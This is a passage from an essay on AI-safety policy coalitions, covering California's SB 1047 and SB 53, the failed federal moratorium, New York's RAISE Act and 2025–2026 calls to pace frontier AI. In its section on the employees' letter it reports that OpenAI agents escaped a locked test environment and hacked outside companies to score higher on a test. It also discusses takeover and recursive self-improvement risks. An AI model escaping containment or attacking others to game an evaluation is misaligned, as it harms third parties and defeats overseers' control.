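In his veto message, Newsom (2024) accepted most of the sponsors' premises. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that the state had no role in regulating AI's effects on national security. This set him apart from OpenAI, which also opposed the bill. He objected to the bill's use of cost and computing power to decide which models to regulate. These are poor measures of danger, he argued, because a smaller, specialised model might be as dangerous or more so, and a law about large models could give the public a "false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a model operated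 in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model.

The weakness raised in the first objection was real. The state agency could have changed the threshold for computing operations starting in 2027, but only the legislature could have lowered the $100 million minimum, as the Assembly committee had acknowledged. Training costs fall quickly, so in a few years a developer might have built a dangerous model for less. But this is a reason to amend the bill or pass a second one, because a law covering only the largest models still protects people better than no law. Astral Codex Ten found Newsom's argument insincere for this reason, and doubted that anyone opposed the bill because it was too lenient towards small models.

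The second objection resembles the position of France, Germany and Italy in 2023. Regulating applications works well for hiring or medicine, where an identifiable company uses the model and has to obey the law, but it fails against terrorism. Astral Codex Ten asked whether a terrorist group that adapted a published model would comply with Californian regulations. The developer is the only party in that chain that a state could impose a duty on in advance.

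It is unclear how much Newsom's stated reasons for the veto mattered. Fortune reported that OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator had registered lobbyists working on the bill. Astral Codex Ten points to Ron Conway, an investor who gave $200,000 to help Newsom survive the 2021 recall election and who apparently lobbied against SB 1047. This shows Conway had access to Newsom, but Newsom also had public reasons to hesitate, including the opposition of eight Democrats in Congress. Polls probably did not move him towards a veto, since Californians favoured the bill by 62 per cent to 25 in a survey whose neutral wording had been agreed by supporters and opponents.

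Newsom also wrote that he had signed more than a dozen bills in the previous 30 days on specific, known risks from AI. The legislature had sent him proposals on deepfakes, misinformation, privacy and workforce disruption, which are closer to the AI ethics agenda than to the extinction statement.

The three sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, stayed together after the veto. They issued a joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), and their supporters promised to keep working on AI safety legislation. Olle's group, Economic Security California Action, also published its own release, *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), which again stressed the accountability of large technology companies and access to CalCompute.

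Their allies disagreed about what to ask for next. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host in the effective altruism movement, asked whether people worried about extinction should join a "popular front" with unions, actors and AI ethics groups behind one large bill. Ball warned that this would turn AI safety into a general campaign against technology. He suggested splitting up SB 1047 and pursuing audits, whistleblower protections or transparency one at a time. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was narrower than SB 1047.

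## Alliances that held in 2025

In 2025, three alliances with members as varied as those of earlier alliances finished their campaigns without breaking up. One stopped Congress from imposing a ten-year suspension of state AI laws. The other two won safety laws in California and New York, though both were much weaker than the bills their sponsors had wanted.

### The ten-year moratorium

In the first half of 2025, Republicans in Congress added a moratorium on state AI laws to President Donald Trump's budget bill. It would have barred states from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI for ten years. Congress offered no national rules to replace them.

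The Senate was handling the bill under budget reconciliation, which lets a simple majority pass a bill but excludes provisions with too little connection to the budget. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to funding. States that wanted a share of $500 million for AI infrastructure and broadband would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws. Inside Privacy reports that the Senate's parliamentarian accepted this version and that the opponents included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors.

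The committee's Democrats published a selection of objections in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*. They chose the statements to show how broad the opposition was, but the words are the organisations' own. Together with objections to a later version, they show what each kind of partner wanted to protect:

- **State officials.** The National Conference of State Legislatures, whose members come from both parties, called the moratorium an overreach that undermined cooperation between states and the federal government.
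- **Unions.** The Teamsters called it a disaster for working people. The International Longshore and Warehouse Union worried about automation in ports, warehouses and hospitals.
- **Social conservatives.** The Institute for Family Studies wanted to save laws against pornographic deepfakes, which it pointed out existed "in blue and red states".
- **Child-safety groups.** Common Sense Media wanted to keep state laws that protect children from social media and AI.
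- **Civil-rights and AI ethics groups.** Data & Society, a research institute, cited discrimination in government programmes and landlords' use of algorithms to set rents.
- **People worried about advanced AI.** Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that AI was moving too fast for a ten-year rule, since it could change the world fundamentally within two.

The organisations opposing the moratorium gave fewer than ten distinct reasons, because several mentioned deepfakes and several others called it a gift to large technology companies. Encode, the youth organisation that had co-sponsored SB 1047, warned about deepfake pornography and scams against the elderly and didn't mention catastrophes. An organisation defending existing laws can easily do this, because it can use any of those laws as an example. By contrast, the 2023 pause letter asked people to sign a description of AI that many of them rejected.

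Some of these partners coordinated closely in a narrow alliance of the kind described earlier, while others wanted the same result and said so separately. More than 130 organisations working on child safety, consumer protection and "responsible innovation" issued a joint statement. Amodei wrote an opinion article. Arkansas's Republican governor, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, celebrated the outcome with the words "This is how you take on big tech!", according to The Markup (2025).

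### A deal for some of the opponents

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who campaigns on children's online safety, was one of four Republican senators who had opposed the moratorium from the start, according to IAPP. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted state laws on subjects such as child safety online, child sexual abuse material, deceptive practices, and the use of a person's name, image or voice.

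These exemptions matched the concerns of Blackburn and the parents and musicians she spoke for, but offered nothing to dockworkers, tenants or people worried about advanced AI. If child-safety groups and artists had accepted them, the remaining opponents would have lost their most sympathetic allies and at least one Republican vote.

However, the exemptions protected such laws only if they dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden", according to the text quoted in Reason. The joint statement, reprinted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, said that many of the child-safety laws existed because of problems that algorithms had caused, so they burdened AI by design and would fail the test. Companies could also use the vague wording to challenge almost any state law in court. Americans for Responsible Innovation,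 a group that campaigns for AI regulation, said that even Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, might not survive.

Common Sense Media complained that the senators had written the new text "without our input" and released it late at night. The senators had negotiated the exemptions for children and artists among themselves, so organisations representing children were free to say that the exemptions did not work. Most of the other partners also attacked the deal within a day, each for its own reasons. The dockworkers' union, for instance, said the deal would still block every state from protecting workers against automation.

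Blackburn withdrew on the evening of 30 June, less than 24 hours after making the deal. Goodwin (2025) quotes her warning that large technology companies could exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives" while federal privacy and online safety laws kept failing in Congress. Her reasons were close to those the child-safety groups had given that day, which suggests that their objections mattered but doesn't show how much other pressure she was under.

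Cruz then told the Senate that the compromise had collapsed (Whitford, 2025, *US Senate drops plan to block state AI laws*). Blackburn joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Susan Collins in sponsoring an amendment to remove the moratorium from the bill. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 at about 4:30 a.m. on 1 July (EPIC, 2025, *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium*). Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, cast the only vote against it (Particle, *Senate Votes 99-1 to Restore State Authority Over AI Regulation*).

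The 99–1 vote to remove the moratorium exaggerates how many senators opposed it. Cruz voted to remove his own measure, presumably because it was already lost. A day earlier, the compromise had looked capable of saving it, and a handful of Republican votes would have decided the outcome. The vote shows only that few senators wanted to defend the moratorium once it was failing.

By the standard used for the other episodes, Blackburn broke with the moratorium's opponents on 29 June and with Cruz on 30 June. None of the organisations whose statements the committee collected joined her in the deal. This fits the ACF's expectation that campaigning groups are slow to reverse their positions. As a senator, Blackburn also had to consider a bill that her president wanted.

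### SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. After the veto, he had asked a group of experts to write a report on regulating the most advanced models. Fei-Fei Li, one of the group's three leaders, had argued in *Fortune* that SB 1047 would harm open-source developers. The group's report, published in June 2025, recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and Scott Wiener based SB 53 on it. This made it harder for Newsom and some of the experts who had opposed SB 1047 to object to the new bill.

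SB 53 left out most of what SB 1047 would have required of developers. It did not require a shutdown capability or ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. It also dropped the requirement that companies renting out computing clusters check their customers, the new state board and the rules on damages. According to the United States Studies Centre, Wiener describes SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law.

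SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework that explains how they deal with catastrophic risks, defined as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage. Developers must also publish a report before they release a new model, and periodically send the state a summary of any risks from using their models internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The state doesn't set a standard for the framework, but it can fine a company for not following its own framework.

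SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect. It allows fines for a false statement or a missing document, whereas SB 1047 allowed fines for unsafe development only after harm or an imminent threat. But SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million, while a first violation of SB 1047 could have cost a company $10 million or more.

The bill had been stronger that summer. In July Wiener accepted amendments described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), including independent audits from 2030, a date chosen to give an auditing industry time to develop. The Assembly then weakened the bill in late August and again on 5 September. The main changes, as the committee and the San Francisco Public Press describe them, were these:

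| Subject | Before the cuts | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | Not required |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Annual revenue above which the full duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Theft of a model's weights | Developer must report it | Developer must report it only if it leads to injury or death |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees in safety roles |
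| Updating who the law covers | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, on the advice of a state department |

Wiener's spokesman said that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics had taken part in the discussions, but Wiener's office would not say who had asked for which edit. There is therefore no way to tell which cut won over which supporter.

### Who supported the new bill

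Two of SB 1047's three sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53. The Secure AI Project, a group concerned with severe risks from advanced AI, replaced the third, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis that legislative staff prepared for the final vote, lists the Action Fund as neither a supporter nor an opponent, and its absence does not count as a break.

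That analysis lists supporters from most of the groups that had fought the moratorium, including the state's labour federation, the Service Employees International Union, Common Sense Media, the Future of Life Institute and TechEquity Action, which works on economic justice in the technology industry. Oakland Privacy, which had wanted changes before it would back SB 1047, supported SB 53 outright. DAIR and the AI Now Institute were again absent from the list, as was the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, at least under its own name.

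Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the last amendments. Anthropic (2025) praised the bill for requiring disclosure instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates". It also said the bill would turn practices that Anthropic and several competitors already followed into law, so that no company would be tempted to drop them. Anthropic still wanted more detail about tests, and wanted regulators to have the power to update the rules. The July draft had given the Attorney General some of that power, but the legislature had just removed it.

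OpenAI's and Meta's positions are harder to establish. Fortune (2025) reported that after the signing OpenAI said it was "pleased" and Meta called the law a positive step. Becker's Hospital Review's *California enacts 1st US law requiring AI safety disclosures* cites a Politico report that neither had publicly opposed it, but GovTech counts both among the largest and most vocal opponents. This may be partly because companies can leave lobbying to trade groups. Tech Policy Press notes that trade groups with some of these companies as members asked Newsom for a veto. Companies risk little by praising a law that has already passed, so the earlier lobbying is better evidence of what they wanted.

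Opposition to SB 53 was much smaller than opposition to SB 1047 had been in 2024. The San Francisco Public Press counts 165 companies and organisations that registered against SB 1047, while the Senate analysis of SB 53 lists eight opponents and quotes a ninth, Chamber of Progress. Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047 and suggested pursuing transparency on its own, called SB 53 a "victory for reasonable voices" in TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*.

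Yet the concessions barely changed the Senate vote. The Senate approved SB 53 by 29 votes to 8, according to the California Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025), and had approved the final SB 1047 by 29 to 9. Wiener had enough votes in the legislature both times, but the weaker text got him the governor's signature, which he had lacked for SB 1047.

The bill's supporters gave up a lot. The expert report had said that developers alone could not fully understand the risks of their models, and that outside assessment was essential. Without audits or access to the passages that companies black out, the state has to trust the developers' own account. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute told the San Francisco Public Press that theft of a model's weights should be a "huge red flag", and that California had left a loophole there. The institute still supported the bill.

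The sponsors had reasons to accept these losses. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project called transparency rules "evidence-generating policy", meaning that the reports would help legislators decide what to regulate later. Economic Security California Action kept CalCompute, the public computing cluster, although the legislature had not funded it. *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53* (2025), a release from its parent organisation, the Economic Security Project, presented CalCompute as a main achievement of the law alongside the transparency rules.

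### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, sponsored by two Democrats, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores. The bill would have barred companies from releasing unsafe models, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

In December, Governor Kathy Hochul crossed out the whole text of the RAISE Act and replaced it with a near copy of SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). New York's governors can sign a bill on condition that the legislature later passes agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that Hochul threatened to veto the bill if she did not get them.

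SB 53, California's compromise, had made New York Governor Kathy Hochul's threat easier to carry out. She could offer a finished law that another Democratic governor had signed and that AI companies said they could accept, so she did not have to defend a veto of the RAISE Act or write an alternative herself.

The sponsors lost the ban on releasing unsafe models, and the fines fell to $1 million and $3 million. The amended law replaces the threshold based on computing spending with SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million, which could miss well-funded start-ups and Chinese developers with low sales, as Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) points out. The final version also drops the initial version's whistleblower protections and independent audits, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

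Supporters of New York's RAISE Act regained some of what they had lost. Companies must report a critical safety incident, or one they reasonably believe has happened, within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules, a power SB 53 gives to no agency.

Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December, a week after Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws. Gounardes called the act the strongest law in the country, and Bores said it proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". Gounardes introduced the amendments himself in January, and the Senate passed them by 58 votes to 1, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. Hochul signed them in March 2026. Politicians have good reasons to present a compromise as a victory, but the two sponsors accepted the same terms,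 and neither blamed the other or voted against them.

### Why these alliances held

An alliance can hold even when its members want a new law rather than to block one. California's sponsors were asking for a new law and had to accept one amendment after another. The alliance against the moratorium may have held because blocking a law is easier than writing one. The Teamsters and the Institute for Family Studies only had to want the same paragraph deleted, and never had to agree on what an AI law should contain.

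The two state laws passed, and companies objected less, because the laws were weak. CSIS finds the same pattern across the country, with the strictest bills failing and those closest to industry practice becoming law. Weakness does not explain why the sponsors stayed together, because the sponsors of SB 1047, a much stricter bill, also stayed together through its veto. The cuts could even have driven some sponsors away, since they removed provisions that groups such as the Future of Life Institute valued. The remaining text still dealt with catastrophic risk. The losses were mostly penalties, deadlines and methods of checking, which are secondary matters in the ACF's sense, the kind campaigners are expected to bargain over. The lost ban on releasing unsafe models is the hardest to call secondary.

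A better-supported explanation is that the alliances held because nobody offered one partner an attractive way out. In California the cuts fell on almost everyone, and no sponsor got its own clause in exchange for abandoning the others. The evidence on New York is thinner, but it shows that both sponsors accepted the same package. The moratorium is the only one of the three cases in which somebody offered part of the alliance a separate concession, and it was so badly drafted that the intended beneficiaries rejected it. Child-safety groups might have refused even a clean exemption out of loyalty to the unions and civil-rights groups in the joint campaign, but Cruz never offered one.

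The moratorium's opponents had also avoided deciding what they would accept in exchange for preemption, a question that would divide them later. Some, such as the National Conference of State Legislatures, objected to Congress taking power from the states, while others objected that Congress would put nothing in its place. Amodei complained that there would be "no national policy as a backstop", and Blackburn that Congress had failed to pass its own protections. A federal law with real safety rules might satisfy Amodei and Blackburn and still be unacceptable to the states. No such law was on offer in June 2025, so the opponents did not have to decide until 2026.

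## Calls to slow AI development, 2025 and 2026

The laws that California and New York passed in 2025 make developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks, but a developer can obey both without slowing down. Campaigners who wanted a slower pace therefore had to ask for it separately. Between October 2025 and November 2026, those calling for one included Prince Harry, a former adviser to Donald Trump and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. Their demands differed a great deal, although they used similar words.

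### A ban with two conditions

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Superintelligence here means AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". It would stay in force until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

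Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, among those who signed the call, along with Prince Harry, his wife Meghan and Hinton. Faith leaders, policymakers and artists also signed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* described a bipartisan coalition with more than 50,000 signatories, and the Institute's page later showed 71,390.

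The Institute's reasons had put critics off the 2023 letter. This time it left them out of the statement and listed several in an introduction, including economic obsolescence, lost civil liberties, national security and extinction. Someone worried about civil liberties could sign without endorsing a claim about extinction. The ban covered something nobody had yet built, so it would not have taken any existing product off the market.

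The two conditions obscure considerable disagreement among signatories. The prohibition amounts to a pause for a signatory who expects scientists to agree within five years, but a permanent ban for one who thinks they never will. The statement does not specify how to measure public support or who would enforce the prohibition. A nationalist and a supporter of international treaties could both sign it and then disagree about whether foreign inspectors may enter American data centres.

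The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the organisers' polling found 64 per cent of people in favour and 5 per cent for the status quo. Organisers choose the questions in their own polls, so the gap between the two figures is better evidence than the exact numbers.

It was hard for the laboratories to join, because several had made superintelligence their stated goal. A year later, Dario Amodei (2026) gave the fullest explanation of a laboratory head's objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, the benefits were great, and he believed that people could build it safely.

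### The employees' letter

In July 2026 people inside the laboratories found wording for a call to slow AI development that their employers could accept. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman, a leading advocate of fast development, said the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to adapt.

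A week later, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at first, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison later counted 1,324.

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were worried about "automated" development, in which AI systems do AI research and so speed up their own improvement. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they called for neither a stop nor a pause, and Nolan's (2026) *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind,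 OpenAI, and Meta* describes tools for slowing down "if it ever becomes necessary".

They turned to a government because the laboratories' situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma. Each laboratory might prefer that everyone slow down, but each would gain most by racing ahead while the others slowed. None can safely slow down first unless it can check on its rivals, and verifying an agreement across borders takes more than a promise between companies.

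OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. This makes it a firmer commitment than the 2023 letters, on which an employee's or executive's signature did not bind the firm. But OpenAI said only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", if development accelerated enough.

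Meta employees signed the letter, but Mowshowitz did not list Meta among the companies that had endorsed it. Many of the endorsing companies had championed open models days earlier, in the letter that Anthropic declined to sign. Companies that disagreed about publishing weights could still agree that they might one day need a way to slow AI development.

Siegler (2026) pointed out in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that, as of August, nobody was formally bound to slow down, but he mentioned two plans that could have that effect. The White House intended to vet frontier models before their wide release, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed, with support from other AI leaders, a standards body to test models from across the industry.

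### Amodei's three steps

In September Amodei went beyond calling for readiness and said it was time to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement, and might outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

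He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Bank supervisors who work inside banks are his precedent. Anthropic committed to this step on its own.
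2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult, so governments would have to help.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought a pause had "made little sense" in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In his view, current models were worth studying, and an extra year or two of that work could greatly reduce the danger.

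Some signatories of the 2023 letter would reject this account of it. Many of them had wanted time to deal with misinformation, job losses and corporate power, and GPT-4 was already strong enough to raise those concerns. Amodei did write that more time would help the public deliberate about AI, but he mainly wanted to use the time for alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend.

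Rao (2026) also backed the idea in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, arguing on behalf of people who want technology to advance quickly that "smooth AI is fast AI". Amodei wants to slow down to avoid a catastrophe, while accelerationists of this kind expect steadier development to be faster. Both can support the same evaluators, but the accelerationists have less reason to accept a slowdown that delays progress overall.

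### What the other chief executives agreed to

Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei that the industry needed to pace the frontier, and that OpenAI would also adopt embedded evaluators. Musk replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Hassabis also expressed support, according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

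Musk then qualified his support. He thought that research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains that this is not pacing, because capabilities grow as fast as before if laboratories keep building and only delay the release of their models. The danger that worried Amodei most, AI that improves itself, arises inside the laboratory before any release.

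Mark Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown. He argued that each laboratory should slow down when safety requires it and already has reason to, because users don't want agents that ignore their instructions and companies are liable for harm. He said Meta had delayed its Muse model "for several months to focus on safety and security" without asking its rivals to wait. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, placed him closer to Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, who had said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can".

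Zuckerberg's argument works best for harms to a company's own customers. Customer demand gives a laboratory little warning about harms to outsiders, such as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to do well on a test. Liability is a better answer, but it fails if the damage exceeds what the company can pay. Anthropic's proposal for SB 1047 had the same weakness.

He nevertheless accepted two things that pacing supporters want. According to Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, he supported independent evaluators and said that other laboratories could follow Meta in devoting most of their computing power to products that serve people and not to "racing towards recursive self-improvement". Zuckerberg objected to joint action more than to restraint. Because Meta had not joined the alliance as a company, his reply was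 a refusal rather than a defection.

### Two proposals on one day

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published a second essay, which outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help build later ones. The government would be able to block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, even if the company meant to use it only internally.

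Anthropic also acted alone. For its next model, it delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. It also began observing a 14-day version of the waiting period (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Smaller research projects continued. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the company had moved dozens of engineers from expanding capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were following.

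Hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safety measures improved and people's own abilities grew. Developers would also have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman suggested setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, along with other tests.

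OpenAI said that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety work, at a "real competitive cost", and that it made such decisions without knowing whether its rivals did the same. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported that the company would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over the future. Altman added that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people it wanted AI to become.

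That is close to the Statement on Superintelligence, which also makes further progress depend on safety and public support. But OpenAI still considered it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and wanted developers to agree on shared standards, whereas the Statement's signatories wanted a prohibition first.

### Four demands

People who call for AI to slow down may be asking for any of four things. The last column shows what a signatory or company would have to do to break its commitment.

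| Demand | Example | Who must act | What would count as a defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ban until conditions hold | Statement on Superintelligence | Governments, presumably | Building superintelligence, or campaigning to permit it, before scientists and the public agree |
| A negotiated slowdown | Amodei's second and third steps | Rival companies, then rival states | Breaking agreed limits, or lobbying against them after asking for them |
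| Readiness to slow down | "Pacing the Frontier" | Governments, with the companies' help | Opposing the tools for verification |
| Restraint by one company | Meta's delay of Muse, Anthropic's delayed training | The company itself | Ending the restraint early or secretly |

The first demand, a ban, is hard to reconcile with the others. A company that wants to proceed carefully can support readiness, negotiation and its own restraint in turn, as Anthropic has done, but a supporter of the ban may see all of these as permission to continue. The third demand attracted the most laboratory staff and required the least of them. Only the first attracted people such as Bannon and Prince Harry.

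Embedded evaluators are the most likely subject for a narrow alliance. Amodei and Altman committed to them, Zuckerberg praised independent evaluators in general, and critics who want a halt also support them. But the term may mean different things. Amodei specified access like an employee's, while Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, wrote in December that OpenAI was allowing "at least some form" of it. An alliance that never agrees on how much evaluators may see would risk the vagueness that Stix and Maas warned about.

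### The people who want a halt

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, welcomed Amodei's second essay but disagreed with its main premise. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) argues that companies should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. He thinks the United States should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. In his view, American companies should resume only if that fails and China is determined to race, and then as slowly as they can without losing.

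The group also estimated how much time various measures would buy. These are medians from its own model, with wide uncertainty:

- Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continues, would put off dangerous capabilities by 2 or 3 days. Lifland thinks this slightly too low.
- A 14-day waiting period that a company kept throughout would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 weeks, and that of nearly all white-collar work by about 4 weeks.
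- A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months.
- A 15 per cent cap on the computing power that companies devote to improving capabilities would delay an explosive acceleration in AI progress by about a year.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their computing power and let an auditor check. In its example, a company that spends 64 per cent of its computing power on capabilities research and 19 per cent on serving customers shifts some of it towards customers and safety. The proposal resembles what Zuckerberg says Meta already does, but adds an auditor. Larsen and Dean thought a year would most likely be too little to prevent AI systems from taking over, and wanted governments to use that year to arrange something more durable.

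These figures suggest that a six-week pause may hardly change when dangerous systems arrive. They can't show that Anthropic's steps are worthless, because they depend on a model built by people who already wanted a longer slowdown, and Anthropic said the purpose of the delay was to improve security and alignment.

Amodei and Lifland differ mainly over how long it takes to make superintelligence safe. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland thinks it will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown without China can't be enough. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. By those estimates, the United States might be able to slow down for about as long as Amodei wants without losing its lead, but not for as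 long as Lifland wants.

Supporters of a long halt also disagree about method. Lifland criticised the plan to block models that reach a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. He doubted that anyone could yet assess the risks well enough and preferred caps on computing power, though he agreed that the government should have the power to block models. Mowshowitz, who had endorsed the employees' letter, questioned Anthropic's whole strategy of setting an example while developing frontier models. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argued that the company encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that its idea of good practice is "woefully inadequate".

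Others attacked Anthropic that November for what they called "handoverism", the intention to let AI systems run the future. In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz thought the company had no plan for that problem and reported that Amodei had replied at length. Evaluators and waiting periods cannot settle this dispute because it is about values.

### The charge of self-interest

Other critics suspected a commercial motive. Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing before the first essay, and it raised $81.3 billion on 19 November, eleven days before the second. Alberto reports that some readers called the first essay a marketing ploy for the listing. He also thought OpenAI and Anthropic were so far ahead that others would struggle to catch up. If so, a joint limit on progress could help them keep their lead.

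Amodei gave these critics something to cite when he wrote that a coordinated slowdown would spare developers from "sacrificing commercial advantage". He may have meant only that no company will agree to be the only one that loses, but the companies already in the lead would lose least.

There is evidence on the other side. Anthropic delayed its own training without waiting for anyone, although its critics estimate that the delay slowed its progress only a little. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also wrote that obeying an AI law should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company that wanted regulation as a shelter would normally ask for that protection. As with the chief executives who signed the extinction statement in 2023, sincere concern and self-interest would lead to many of the same actions.

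Alberto quotes the Chinese state-run newspaper *Global Times* calling Amodei's plan an attempt to keep an American monopoly and shut China out of the governance of AI. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, notes that Amodei also wants to restrict exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He considers those controls necessary to keep the lead that would make a slowdown possible. They also make his third step harder, because he is asking China to join an agreement whose other parties intend to keep it behind.

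Alberto reports that Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". His administration later produced an accord with AI companies that, according to Amodei, advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators.

### An alliance without a test

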